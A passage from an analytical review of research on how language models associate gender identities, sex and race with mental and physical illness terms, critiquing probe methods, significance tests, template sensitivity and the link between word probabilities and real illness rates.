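| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.6 billion | 2 |

Hafner and colleagues call the link between gender-diverse identities and mental illness consistent, which is fair for GPT-2 and the Mistral models. But the largest Llama has a significant gap only for "transgender" and "nonbinary", and the two smallest T5 models have one each. The stars that mark significant gaps don't show their direction. After "transgender", the terms T5 Small raises most are diarrhoea, hearing loss and kidney inflammation, and the three it raises least are all mental illness terms, so its one significant gap may be in the opposite direction to the link the paper describes.

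T5 may not have learned much about these words. In a separate test, Hafner and colleagues found that T5 3B gave every identity term except "a man" and "a woman" a lower probability than random nouns such as "windscreen". They suggest that the model may not recognise the terms as referring to people. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mixtral also ranks "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" below random nouns and still has clear gaps, so a model may rarely produce a word yet strongly favour certain words after it.

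### How large is the shift?

The paper gives no average log probability ratio for any model, descriptor or group of illnesses. It plots the ratios as curves on an axis from −10 to +10, which is too coarse to show whether a typical mental illness term became 20% more probable after "nonbinary" or five times more probable.

The significance levels imply a minimum for how often a mental term has a higher ratio than a physical one. The Mann–Whitney test compares every mental term with every physical term, which makes 40 × 70 = 2,800 pairs, and counts those in which the mental term has the higher ratio. If the two groups did not differ, the count would average 1,400, with a standard deviation of about 161. A two-sided p < 0.001 requires a count at least 3.29 standard deviations from 1,400. In the direction that Hafner and colleagues describe, that is roughly 1,930 pairs, or 69%. For p < 0.05,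 61% is enough.

So in GPT-2 Medium, where every descriptor reaches p < 0.001, a randomly chosen mental term has a higher ratio than a randomly chosen physical term at least 69% of the time. This is a clear tendency with many possible exceptions, but it concerns only the order of the terms, which could be the same even if every ratio were tiny.

### The result for women

RoBERTa-large and the three larger GPT-2 models also have a significant gap for "a woman". Hafner and colleagues report no such gap in T5, Llama or Mixtral, and where it exists they describe it as weaker than for transgender and gender-diverse descriptors. In their press release, *AI's limited understanding of gender puts health equity at risk*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) wrote that many models link transgender and gender-diverse people, and to a lesser extent women, to mental illness, which makes the result for women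 sound more general than it is.

In two of the Llama models, the three terms that rise most after "a woman" are all physical (skin inflammation, kidney inflammation and, depending on the model, tapeworm or viral skin infections). In the largest Llama, the top three are all mental (body dysmorphia, dysthymia and post-traumatic stress), but so are two of the bottom three (antisocial personality and obsessive-compulsive disorder). That model seems to associate particular disorders with each sex without linking mental illness as a whole to women.

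### Which illnesses rise and fall

For every model and descriptor, Hafner and colleagues list the three terms with the highest ratios and the three with the lowest. These are the terms that changed most compared with "a man", not necessarily the most probable completions. The table shows these terms for two descriptors in the largest model of each family.

| Model | Highest after "transgender" | Lowest after "transgender" | Highest after "nonbinary" | Lowest after "nonbinary" |
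|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | seasonal affective disorder, depersonalization disorder, intermittent explosive disorder | parasites, coronavirus, lung disease | body dysmorphia, seasonal affective disorder, depersonalization disorder | dracunculiasis, lung disease, lymphoma |
| GPT-2 XL | post-traumatic stress, somatic symptom disorder, panic disorder | bulimia nervosa, kleptomania, coronavirus | dissociative identity, post-traumatic stress, seasonal affective disorder | lung disease, bulimia nervosa, coronavirus |
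| T5 3B | lung disease, diabetes, viral skin infections | dracunculiasis, tuberculosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder | viral skin infections, seasonal affective disorder, body dysmorphia | Parkinson's, iron deficiency, self-harm |
| Mixtral 8x7B | body dysmorphia, somatic symptom disorder, acute stress disorder | viral skin infections, skin inflammation, parasitic worm infections | body dysmorphia, somatic symptom disorder, anorexia nervosa | skin inflammation, high blood pressure, parasitic worm infections |
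| Llama 3.1 70B | body dysmorphia, excoriation, depersonalization disorder | hepatitis, iron deficiency, parasitic worm infections | body dysmorphia, autism, excoriation | viral skin infections, scabies, iron deficiency |

Across these five models, mental terms fill 60 of the 75 places at the top of the lists for the five transgender and gender-diverse descriptors. Mental terms make up 36% of the vocabulary, so a random draw would put them in about 27 of those places. They fill 17 of the 75 places at the bottom.

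The pattern is strongest for "nonbinary" and "genderqueer". For "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", some of the top terms look like noise because no familiar stereotype explains them. After "genderfluid", the three highest terms include gout in Mixtral and measles in the largest Llama. After "two-spirit", the three highest in Mixtral include Hodgkin's disease.

Body dysmorphia accounts for eight of the top places when "a woman" is included, with four after "nonbinary", two after "transgender", and one each after "genderqueer" and "a woman". No diagnosis dominates in every model. GPT-2 XL never has body dysmorphia in its top three and mostly raises post-traumatic stress, dissociative identity and narcissistic personality. Results also differ between related conditions. Anorexia is among the highest terms in Mixtral after "nonbinary", while bulimia is among the lowest in GPT-2 XL after four of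 the five descriptors.

To illustrate the findings for general readers, Hafner reports that GPT-2 is more likely to predict "post-traumatic stress" after "genderqueer" than after "a man", and less likely to predict "coronavirus". Both examples are correct, but in GPT-2 XL neither pattern is specific to gender-diverse people. Post-traumatic stress is among the three highest terms for all six descriptors, including "a woman", and coronavirus is among the three lowest for all six. When a term shifts in the same direction for every descriptor relative to "a man", the phrase "a man" itself probably explains part of the shift.

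### Rising mental terms and falling physical terms

The significant gaps differ in direction. In RoBERTa-large, mental illness terms are more probable after "nonbinary" than after "a man", which is what most people would call pathologisation. In Mixtral, physical illness terms become less probable after "transgender". The fifteen lowest-ranked terms for transgender and gender-diverse descriptors in Mixtral are all physical, mainly skin complaints, worm infections and high blood pressure.

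Part of Mixtral's gap therefore comes from lower probabilities for physical terms such as rashes and parasites, but we can't tell how large a part without average ratios for the physical and mental terms. Whether the gap comes from lower physical or higher mental probabilities may matter little in medicine if the physical terms that fall are for conditions patients might plausibly have, since a doctor who underrates the chance of a physical illness makes much the same mistake as one who overrates the chance of a mental one. A lower probability for high blood pressure could mislead someone about a patient in Oxford, but a lower probability for parasitic worms rarely would.

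### Women and men in the earlier study

In 2022, Lin and colleagues compared women and men by hiding the subject of sentences about illness and adding up the probabilities of female and male words. They tested three masked models: RoBERTa, trained on general text; MentalRoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained further on posts about mental health, many from Reddit; and ClinicalLongformer, trained on hospital notes.

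| Model | Mental illness: female / male | Gap | Physical illness: female / male | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 32.1% / 18.6% | +13.4 | 23.4% / 19.8% | +3.5 |
| MentalRoBERTa | 23.8% / 19.2% | +4.7 | 23.9% / 24.5% | −0.6 |
| ClinicalLongformer | 9.7% / 14.0% | −4.3 | 8.7% / 13.7% | −5.0 |

The gaps are percentage-point differences between unrounded figures. In RoBERTa the preference for female subjects is about 13 points for mental illness and 4 for physical illness, so most of it is specific to mental illness. It is also large compared with the variation between sentences. The standardised effect size (Cohen's d) is 1.6, and 0.8 counts as large.

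RoBERTa is the only model family that both studies tested, and their results partly agree. In Hafner and colleagues' test, RoBERTa-large shows a significant lean towards mental illness for "a woman", but RoBERTa-base does not.

The gap is 5 points in MentalRoBERTa, down from 13 in RoBERTa, but part of the drop comes from a general shift towards male words, because the gap for physical illness fell too. Subtracting the physical gap from the mental gap leaves 9.9 points in RoBERTa and 5.3 in MentalRoBERTa, so the extra training roughly halved the link specific to mental illness. MentalRoBERTa also gives gender-neutral words such as "they" and "friend" 24% of the probability, against 7% in RoBERTa. Lin and colleagues noticed that one of its frequent choices is "OP", Reddit's abbreviation for the original poster, so at least part of the apparent neutrality comes from the way Reddit users write.

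Lin and colleagues also report that the gap widens as sentences move from having an illness to getting help for it. They conclude that the models have absorbed the social expectation that men seek and receive less care. RoBERTa's figures for physical illness make this less convincing:

| Sentences about | Gap for mental illness | Gap for physical illness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| having a diagnosis | +11.4 | −1.2 | 12.6 |
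| looking for treatment | +12.6 | +5.8 | 6.8 |
| receiving treatment | +15.3 | +4.3 | 11.0 |

The preference for women grows from 11 to 15 points in the mental illness sentences, but this alone is weak evidence of an expectation about men and mental health care, because treatment also moves the physical illness sentences towards women. Once the physical gap is subtracted, the link with women is strongest for simply having a diagnosis. RoBERTa may associate women with seeking treatment of any kind, but the physical illness sentences about therapists and psychiatrists are too odd to settle this.

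### Blame, anger and help

The second half of Lin and colleagues' study concerns attitudes to people who are ill. It uses the Attribution Questionnaire, a psychological survey with 27 questions about Harry, a man with schizophrenia, covering nine kinds of stigma. Lin and colleagues turned the questions into sentences such as "I feel irritated by a ___ with [diagnosis]" and again measured whether the models filled the blank with female or male words. When a model predicted a neutral word such as "friend", they had it predict a word to go in front, up to three times, to see whether an added word indicated a gender.

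All three models gave female words a higher probability than male words in sentences about being willing to help someone with a mental illness (11% to 7% in RoBERTa, 10% to 4% in MentalRoBERTa and 9% to 5% in ClinicalLongformer). The same was true in sentences about accepting the person as an employee, a tenant or a companion on the daily drive (22% to 14% in RoBERTa). Lin and colleagues take this to mean that the models portray men with mental illnesses as people whom others avoid and don't help.

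MentalRoBERTa had the smaller gap in the first test but did worse on sentences expressing hostile attitudes. In sentences expressing anger at someone with a mental illness, it predicted female words with 25% probability and male words with 14%. In sentences blaming the person for the illness, it predicted them with 6% and 3%. RoBERTa showed no significant difference between female and male words for either type of sentence.

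The change is larger still for fear, which Lin and colleagues discuss less. In sentences about being afraid of someone with a mental illness, RoBERTa favoured male words over female words by 20% to 11%, while MentalRoBERTa favoured female words by 19% to 7%. RoBERTa linked men with being feared about as strongly when the illness was physical, so the link probably reflects a general idea of men as frightening. MentalRoBERTa's link between women and being feared was significantly stronger for mental illness than for physical illness. This link may come from posts about a girlfriend, wife or mother who is ill, but Lin and colleagues did not examine the training text.

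### Why a link with women may also harm men

Lin and colleagues see the 13-point gap as a risk to both sexes. A diagnostic tool built on a model that associates psychiatric illness with women might over-diagnose women and overlook men with depression. They stress the second risk because psychologists have found that men receive fewer mental health diagnoses but are also less likely to seek help and often go undiagnosed, with stigma among the main barriers. Text about diagnosed patients would then mention too few men, and a model trained on it would underrepresent them too.

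A gap of 13 points could mean that the model links women with mental illness too strongly, links men with it too weakly, or both. The probe can't show which without an outside standard for how often each gender should appear. Lin and colleagues largely accept this. They write that favouring one gender does not by itself imply anything about how a model should behave, and they did not test any medical application. The same problem affects tests of transgender and nonbinary descriptors. A ratio of zero is not necessarily ideal there, because a model with no association at all might fail to recognise real distress.

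### Models trained on hospital notes

On average, ClinicalLongformer assigns male words a higher probability than female words, by about 4 points for mental illness and 5 for physical illness. The two gaps do not differ significantly, so Lin and colleagues conclude that the model predicts male words more often in general. Gender-neutral words, especially "patient", receive 60% of the probability.

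The male preference has exceptions. In the plain diagnosis sentences, ClinicalLongformer favours men for mental illness (10% against 7%) but women for physical illness (9% against 7%). In the sentences about attitudes, it mostly favours women, for example by 28% against 17% for pity towards people with mental illnesses.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar shift two years earlier. They took SciBERT, a masked model of scientific text, and trained it further on intensive care notes from a Boston hospital, the same collection ClinicalLongformer was trained on. Their scores are log probabilities corrected for how common each gendered word is. For mental illness, the female score was 0.25 above the male score in SciBERT and 0.35 below it after the extra training.

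Training on the notes made the model favour men for nearly every topic, and the shift from women to men was among the weakest for mental illness. For heart disease, diabetes and hypertension, the average difference went from 0.10 in favour of women to 0.84 in favour of men. Compared with these physical illnesses, mental illness leaned towards women by 0.15 before the training and by 0.50 after it. HIV had the largest male lean, at 1.86.

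### Race, other identities and newer models

Tests of race mostly measure words other than illness names. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) examined another masked model trained on the Boston notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted eight combinations of race and gender, and compared how probable the model found words about behaviour with how probable it found them for a white man. "Agitated" became less probable for Black men and women and more probable for Hispanic and Asian men. "Confused" became less probable for Hispanic men and women.

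Agitation and confusion can be psychiatric symptoms, so this is the closest thing to a racial counterpart of the gender results, and it doesn't show a uniform tendency to pathologise minorities. But the evidence is thin because, judging by Soetan's test statistics, the comparisons rest on about nine sentences for "agitated" and five for "confused". Soetan reports that every significant result remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, but one has a p-value of 0.050, which is possible only if every test included in the correction was significant. The correction therefore seems to have left out the tests with nonsignificant results.

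Zhang and colleagues give one example from SciBERT. They wrote that a patient "became belligerent and violent" and had the model fill in where the patient was sent. It filled in the hospital for a "caucasian" or "white" patient, and prison for an "african", "african american" or "black" patient. The model associated the same behaviour with medical care when the patient was white and with crime when the patient was Black. A test that looked only for excess illness words would miss this bias, or even count it as favouring the Black patient.

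*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) covers race and actual diseases, including HIV/AIDS, lupus and tuberculosis. It counts how often disease names occur within 100 words of a racial or ethnic term in training text, and compares the counts with GPT-4's estimates and with real prevalence. It doesn't measure the probability of an illness word after an identity descriptor.

None of these studies measures illness terms after descriptors of religion, sexual orientation or disability. Hafner and colleagues tested only in English and make no claims about other languages, in which gender and sex may relate differently. Lin and colleagues based their sentences about attitudes on a survey in standard American English. The newest models in Hafner and colleagues' audit have knowledge that ends in 2023, and Soetan's 2026 study uses a model from 2019, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the models people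 use today.

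## How far can the probe results be trusted?

In Hafner and colleagues' test, a significant gap means that mental illness terms became more likely relative to physical illness terms when, for example, "nonbinary" replaced "a man" in one sentence. Concluding that a model pathologises nonbinary people requires assuming that the change of identity caused the gap and that other sentences would show it too. The audit did not test either assumption directly.

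### Grammar and unusual traits

"A man" is a noun phrase and "nonbinary" is an adjective, so swapping one for the other changes the grammar as well as the identity. This could matter because many adjectives that follow "The person who is" describe states of health, such as "ill", "depressed", "pregnant" or "diabetic". Noun phrases in the same position more often name jobs and roles, such as "a lawyer" or "a tenant". A model that has learned this pattern might give symptoms a higher probability after almost any adjective.

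Hafner and colleagues compared six descriptors with "a man". Only "a woman" has the same grammar, and it also has the weakest and least consistent gap. The researchers attribute this to how models treat different identities, but an effect of grammar would look much the same. Grammar can't explain all the differences, because the largest Llama model has a significant gap after some adjectives ("transgender" and "nonbinary") but not others ("genderqueer" and "genderfluid"). Still, they could easily rule out an effect of grammar by using "male" as the reference descriptor, or by writing "The nonbinary teacher has" and "The male teacher has".

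A related problem is what linguists call markedness. Writers seldom mention a trait that readers would assume, so when they do mention a trait, it suggests that the trait is relevant to what follows. A sentence that begins "The person who is left-handed has" might well continue with a finding from a medical study. The comparison with physical illnesses controls for part of this effect, but if unusual traits tend to come up in writing about personality or the brain, the probability of mental illness terms will rise more than that of physical illness terms after any unusual trait.

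In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) dealt with a similar problem when studying Chilean surnames. Elite surnames are often rarer than others, so a model might react to their rarity and not to the social class they suggest. Abdullah X therefore added ten rare surnames not associated with any particular class. All eight models linked the elite surnames with prestigious schools and universities more strongly than they linked the added ones, so rarity alone did not explain the association.

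Hafner and colleagues' illness test has no equivalent of the rare surnames. Four adjectives could serve:

| Control | What it shares with "nonbinary" | What an equally large gap would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| male | grammar | any adjective has this effect |
| left-handed | grammar, a minority trait | any unusual trait has this effect |
| heterosexual | grammar, a statement about identity | stating a sexual or gender identity is enough |
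| cisgender | grammar, the vocabulary of writing about gender | the topic matters more than the particular identity |

If "nonbinary" had a large gap and all four controls had gaps near zero, that would be strong evidence that the model links mental illness with being nonbinary. If a control also had a sizeable gap, it would need to be subtracted from the gap for "nonbinary". In the earlier invented example, the gap between depression and pneumonia was 2.08 for "nonbinary". If it were 1.80 for "left-handed", only 0.28 could be attributed to anything other than the trait being unusual.

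The controls also have problems. Medical researchers have studied left-handedness in connection with schizophrenia, so adding traits such as "red-haired" and "vegetarian" would help. "Cisgender" is harder to interpret because people mostly use it in contrast to "transgender". A large gap for "cisgender" would show that the model doesn't single out trans people, but it could also mean that so much text about trans people concerns mental illness that the association has spread to the other words in that text.

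### One sentence

All 61 of the significant gaps come from the same sentence. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested how much such results depend on wording. One of their experiments used RoBERTa-base, which is also among the sixteen models in the audit, and the template "[person] is [trait]". They counted how many traits the model associated more with men than with women:

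| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| [person] is [trait] | 22% | 21% |
| [person] was [trait] | 67% | 71% |
| [person] can be described as [trait] | 6% | 3% |

Changing "is" to "was" made a model that had linked most traits with women link most of them with men. The measure somewhat exaggerates this instability because it records only which way each trait leans, so a small shift can flip many traits that were close to neutral. In a separate experiment on sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 reworded templates changed the verdict on gender bias, but only one of the 13 reversed the direction of the bias.

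Rewording matters because the sentence determines which other words compete with illness terms for probability. After "has", these include words for anything else a person can have, such as a job or a dog. After "has been diagnosed with", nearly all the probability goes to illnesses, whoever the sentence describes. A descriptor can then hardly raise the probability of mental and physical terms together, so the log probability ratios mostly show how the model divides its probability among illnesses. The gap could shrink, grow or reverse between the two sentences, and the ranking of models could change. If one model had a gap of 1.2 after "has" and 0.4 after "has been diagnosed with", and another had 0.8 after both, the first would look more biased only after "has".

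Newer models' answers vary less with wording than RoBERTa-base's, but they still vary. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight recent models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, using five equivalent wordings, and 17% of the answers changed with the wording. Some of this variation is random. With three wordings, 10.5% of answers changed on average, compared with 6.3% when the same question was repeated three times. The models' ranking mostly stayed the same across wordings, but changing the task format reversed the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of models. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (2024) also found that changing the prompt can change how models rank.

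Gan and colleagues then compared two ways of auditing a model with 200 answers. Audits that used a single template were off by 10.6 percentage points from the model's average score across 360 templates, while audits that spread the questions over many templates were off by 1.9. The templates differed in task, tone and the role the model had to play as well as in wording, so paraphrase accounts for only part of the error.

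Rewording doesn't always matter. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked two closed models to rate places on matters such as how intelligent the residents are, and neither model looked less biased under the original wording than under four rewordings. The wording mainly affected how often one model refused to answer, in one case raising the rate from 10% to 61%. Lin and colleagues' probe is also somewhat reassuring, since RoBERTa favoured female subjects in all three groups of sentences about mental illness. The gap after "nonbinary" has been tested with only one sentence, so we don't know whether it is equally robust.

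### Words the model barely knows

Hafner and colleagues conclude that some models have no meaningful representation of words like "genderqueer", and also that most models pathologise the people these words describe. These conclusions seem to conflict, because it is hard to see how a model could learn a stereotype about genderqueer people without a meaningful representation of the word. But the first conclusion is based on a comparison with random nouns, which shows only that some models rarely produce the word. Those models may still process it well when it appears in their input, and the illness test can then reveal a real association.

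If a word is rare in a model's training data, the model's predictions may depend on the word's pieces. "Genderqueer" contains "queer", which was long an insult, "genderfluid" contains "fluid", and "two-spirit" contains "spirit". An association with illness could come from any of these. Researchers could check by inventing descriptors from similar pieces, such as "gendersolid" or "three-spirit". If "gendersolid" produced the same gap as "genderfluid", the gap would come from the form of the word. They could also test whether the model has learned the real word, for example by checking whether "their" is more probable after "The genderqueer student forgot" than after "The male student forgot".

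If the word "genderqueer" in a medical record pushes a model towards psychiatric explanations, it may not matter to the patient whether the model reacted to the whole word or to a fragment of it. The remedy does depend on the source of the association, because removing hostile text about genderqueer people from the training data would do little about an association that came from somewhere else.

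### What the significance test assumes

The Mann–Whitney test compares the ranks of the mental and physical terms. Its p-value assumes that the 110 log probability ratios are independent, but ratios for related illnesses aren't.

The mental list includes five personality disorders and three eating disorders, and the physical list includes several names for parasites. If "nonbinary" makes a model more likely to predict the name of a personality disorder, the probabilities of all five terms may rise together, but the test counts them as five separate pieces of evidence.

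Treating related terms as independent can make the p-value much too small. Suppose a mental term has a higher ratio than a physical term in 69% of pairs. With 40 mental and 70 physical terms, all independent, the p-value is about 0.0009. But if the terms form 10 families of mental illness and 14 of physical illness, and all the terms in a family vary together, there are only 24 independent observations. The same 69% then gives a p-value of about 0.12, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Real terms are less closely correlated than this, so the correct p-value probably lies somewhere in between.

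The comparisons also depend on each other. Within each model, all six use the same probabilities for "a man", so anything peculiar about that phrase affects all six gaps. The four GPT-2 models were trained on the same text. Their 22 significant gaps are therefore much weaker evidence than 22 separate experiments would be.

An accident of wording can shift a model's probabilities in the same way on every run, just as a bathroom scale that is two kilos out gives the same wrong weight every time. The fact that the probabilities are deterministic therefore doesn't justify Hafner and colleagues' claim, made in discussing their test of gender and sex, that "even small differences in probability are meaningful".

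Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, report no statistical uncertainty for their word-probability tests because they regard the set of prompts as fixed, a position close to that of Hafner and colleagues. This is reasonable if the claim concerns only those prompts. For a broader claim about how a model represents nonbinary people, however, the sentence and the illness terms are a small sample of the many that the researchers could have used.

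*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) shows how to handle this. It tested models that make quick decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Most of them give the same answer every time, but Havinga still calculated margins of error by repeatedly drawing new samples of the test items and recomputing the result. Each of the 70 decisions had 45 versions, with people of different ages and races, but Havinga counted each decision once because its versions are so alike. An illness test could do the same with families of illnesses and a few dozen sentences.

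### Do probe scores predict behaviour?

A gap that remained after all these checks would still be only a difference in word probabilities. Researchers call this intrinsic bias, and they call bias in a system that performs a task extrinsic bias. They have been comparing the two for years, but mostly for gender and occupations, and none of the comparisons below involves illness terms.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, studied word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word by a fixed list of numbers. They strengthened or weakened the biased associations in the embeddings, then used the altered embeddings to train hundreds of systems either to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech. They checked whether the systems' errors changed to match, and found a moderate positive correlation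 in a few set-ups and no correlation or a negative one in most.

Part of the problem was a mismatch between the tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words in both measurements, and found moderate to high correlations for the pronoun task but still little or none for hate speech. Conversely, in *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation fell to almost nothing (r² = 0.025) when the internal score came from a different dataset. A probe seems to predict behaviour best when it closely resembles the task, and the prompt "The person who is nonbinary has" doesn't much resemble a medical consultation.

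Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, studied RoBERTa after further training on two tasks. The model's original associations correlated with its later errors at 0.43 when it guessed people's occupations from their biographies, and at 0.59 when it flagged toxic comments. But the data used for the further training explained most of these correlations. Reducing the original bias barely helped, and the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

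Most people now prompt language models without further training that could overwrite the original associations. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, argue that the earlier results don't carry over to this case. They measured which of two occupations a model linked with "he" or "she", first from its word probabilities and then from its answers to multiple-choice questions. They scored bias the same way in both tests, and the two scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models. With a different set of questions, the correlation was at least 0.69 for religion and 0.47 for sexual orientation. Because both measurements used the same sentences, these correlations are better evidence that a bias survives a change of format than that it predicts behaviour in a new task.

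Lum and colleagues had seven chat models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English, and compared the gender bias in these more realistic tasks with the results of three short tests. Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased in every short test, but in only two of the nine comparisons based on realistic writing, where chance would give three. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so there may have been no stable pattern for the short tests to predict.

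Abdullah X's study of surnames most directly compares models' associations with their decisions. When forced to guess, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave a probability of high status that was 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones. But when it scored otherwise identical applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, the surname made almost no difference. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, though with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.8. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of anti-Muslim bias in six models, found a correlation of 0.34 across individual prompts between bias in plain text completion and bias in tasks where the model acts as an agent.

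| Study | Behaviour | Compared across | Correlation with the simpler test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues | recognising occupations | 28 occupations | 0.43 |
| Steed and colleagues | flagging toxic comments | 50 identity terms | 0.59 |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | multiple-choice answers | 40 occupations | 0.94 or more |
| *MIRAGE* | acting as an agent | prompts | 0.34 |
| Abdullah X | scoring applicants | 8 models | 0.20 |

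These studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. A high correlation across occupations means that a model which links nurses with women in one test also does so in another. Lum and colleagues tested whether the model with the lowest score is the safest one to use, which that correlation doesn't show. For illness terms, a probe might correctly indicate which diagnoses a model leans towards for nonbinary patients and still be useless for choosing between two models.

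Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues provide the best evidence that internal associations matter in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025). They trained three open models to assign more equal probabilities to "women" and "men" as answers to questions such as who often struggles to repay a loan. In most settings, the models' later predictions about credit, employment and income also became fairer. This contradicts Steed and colleagues' result, perhaps because the questions closely resembled the later tasks.

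How a shift in probability affects a decision also depends on how close the decision was. In Havinga's tests, replacing a man with a woman changed only between 1% and 3.5% of yes-or-no decisions, because most weren't close. But when one model had to guess whether a boy or a girl had written a neutral phrase, it gave "girl" an average probability of only 0.59, yet "girl" was the more probable answer 89% of the time. A slight bias towards anxiety could likewise make a large difference to a patient with vague chest pain but none to one with a broken leg.

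### What polite answers hide

Defenders of probes can accept most of this and still argue that asking a model directly is worse. A chat model that declines to generalise about nonbinary people may have learned to avoid such statements while keeping the underlying associations. Hafner and colleagues cite Hofmann and colleagues' finding that efforts to remove bias from language models reduced openly racist stereotypes but worsened covert ones triggered by dialect.

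Abdullah X's results support this up to a point. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max declined to infer anything from a surname whenever they had the option, but both favoured elite surnames when they had to give numbers, which shows that their refusals hid a real association. However, they scored applicants with elite and common surnames practically the same, so the association did not affect the decision.

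Lum and colleagues criticise short tests, but they point out that anyone could estimate a model's word probabilities by having it complete the same sentence thousands of times and counting the results. A probe is therefore a quick way to measure what a model would write, including words it would write too rarely for an ordinary test to catch.

The probe is less useful for showing that a model is safe. In *MIRAGE*, about 38% of the prompts that produced strong bias when the model acted as an agent produced little bias when it only completed the text. A hospital that relied on a clean probe result could miss this bias.

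## Do the associations reflect real illness rates or how groups are written about?

Some of the groups in these tests have higher recorded rates of depression and anxiety than others. A model that makes "depression" more probable after "transgender" may therefore only reflect a real difference in illness rates, in which case "bias" seems the wrong word. The largest probing study, by Hafner and colleagues, doesn't answer this serious objection. They write that comparing the associations with medical knowledge was beyond the scope of their work.

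### Recorded rates and minority stress

The figures for women and men are fairly reliable. In the US government's national health survey for 2013–2016, 10.4% of women and 5.5% of men had depression. Keough (2026) reproduced these estimates from the raw data in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives typical ratios of 1.5 to 2 women for every man for both major depression and generalised anxiety disorder.

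Even good surveys can give different results depending on what they measure and how. In Keough's figures, Black adults score slightly higher than white adults on a depression questionnaire (averages of 3.24 and 2.91 on a scale of 0 to 24). But in the official US figures collected in *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024), mental illness of any kind is less common among Black adults (21.4%) than among white adults (23.9%). The average questionnaire score for all adults rose from 2.98 in 2005–2018 to 3.97 in 2021–2023. Over the same period the survey moved from interviewers to computers, and people report stigmatised symptoms more readily on a computer, so part of the rise may not be real.

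The evidence for transgender and nonbinary people is much weaker. The national survey can't identify transgender adults, and Keough found no federal benchmark for their depression scores. Researchers have mostly relied on volunteers instead. In the 2015 U.S. Transgender Survey, which had nearly 28,000 respondents, 39% reported serious psychological distress in the previous month, compared with about 5% of the US population. Volunteers aren't a random sample, so this nearly eightfold difference is a rough indication. The direction of the difference is much less doubtful than its size, and WHO/Europe also reports a higher risk of mental ill health.

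The usual explanation is minority stress, a theory that the psychologist Ilan Meyer set out in 2003 for lesbian, gay and bisexual people and that others later extended to transgender people. It holds that members of a stigmatised group face stress beyond what everyone experiences. Some of this extra stress comes from events such as violence, rejection by family or losing a job. The rest comes from living with the possibility of such events, which leads people to expect rejection, hide who they are and sometimes come to share others' contempt for them. Over years, this stress makes depression and anxiety more likely.

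Much of the evidence for the theory is correlational, and people who are already depressed may notice or remember more hostility. But if the theory is broadly right, the higher rate results from how people are treated and should fall where they are treated better. A model that links "transgender" directly to "depression" leaves out that treatment, so it would make the same prediction for someone with a supportive family as for someone whose parents threw them out.

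### Why word probability is not prevalence

Suppose that everything people write is true. The chance that a sentence about a member of group g continues with illness i is then the product of two quantities. One is the rate r at which members of the group have the illness. The other is the chance m that a writer describing such a person mentions the illness at that point:

P(i | g) = r(i, g) × m(i, g)

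Dividing by the same expression for the reference descriptor g′ and taking logarithms gives the log probability ratio:

LPR(g, i) = log [r(i, g) / r(i, g′)] + log [m(i, g) / m(i, g′)]

The first term is the difference in illness rates, and the second is the difference in how people write. If an illness is three times as common in one group and writers mention it equally readily in both, the log ratio is log 3, or about 1.10. On the same assumption, an illness 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men would give a log ratio of 0.41 to 0.69.

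A model that produced exactly 1.10 could still be wrong about the illness, because other combinations give the same number:

| How much more common the illness is | How much more often writers mention it | Log probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | equally often | 1.10 |
| equally common | 3 times | 1.10 |
| 6 times | half as often | 1.10 |
| 3 times | 10 times | 3.40 |

Writers probably mention illness more often for some groups than for others, partly because of reporting bias, the tendency to write about what is notable. *Seeds of Stereotypes* discusses one form of it, the "white default", in which writers name a person's race mainly when the person isn't white. Much of the text about a small group may also concern its health care, including clinic websites, diagnostic criteria, court cases about treatment and reports on surveys like the one above. An article about a nonbinary person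 with depression may mention the depression because the article is about mental health, while an article about a man with depression may cover his football career and not mention it. Some text is also false, and posts that call transgender people mentally ill add to the association regardless of how many are ill.

A model's ratios can easily match real illness rates, as Lin and colleagues' study shows. RoBERTa gave female words 1.7 times the probability of male words in sentences about mental illness, which is within the real range of 1.5 to 2. But the same sentences gave a ratio of 1.2 in MentalRoBERTa and 0.7 in ClinicalLongformer, although only the models' training text had changed between the tests, and the population was the same. To show that a model has learned real rates, researchers would have to compare its ratios with survey figures across many illnesses and groups, and find that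 they rise and fall together.

### Associations that illness rates don't easily explain

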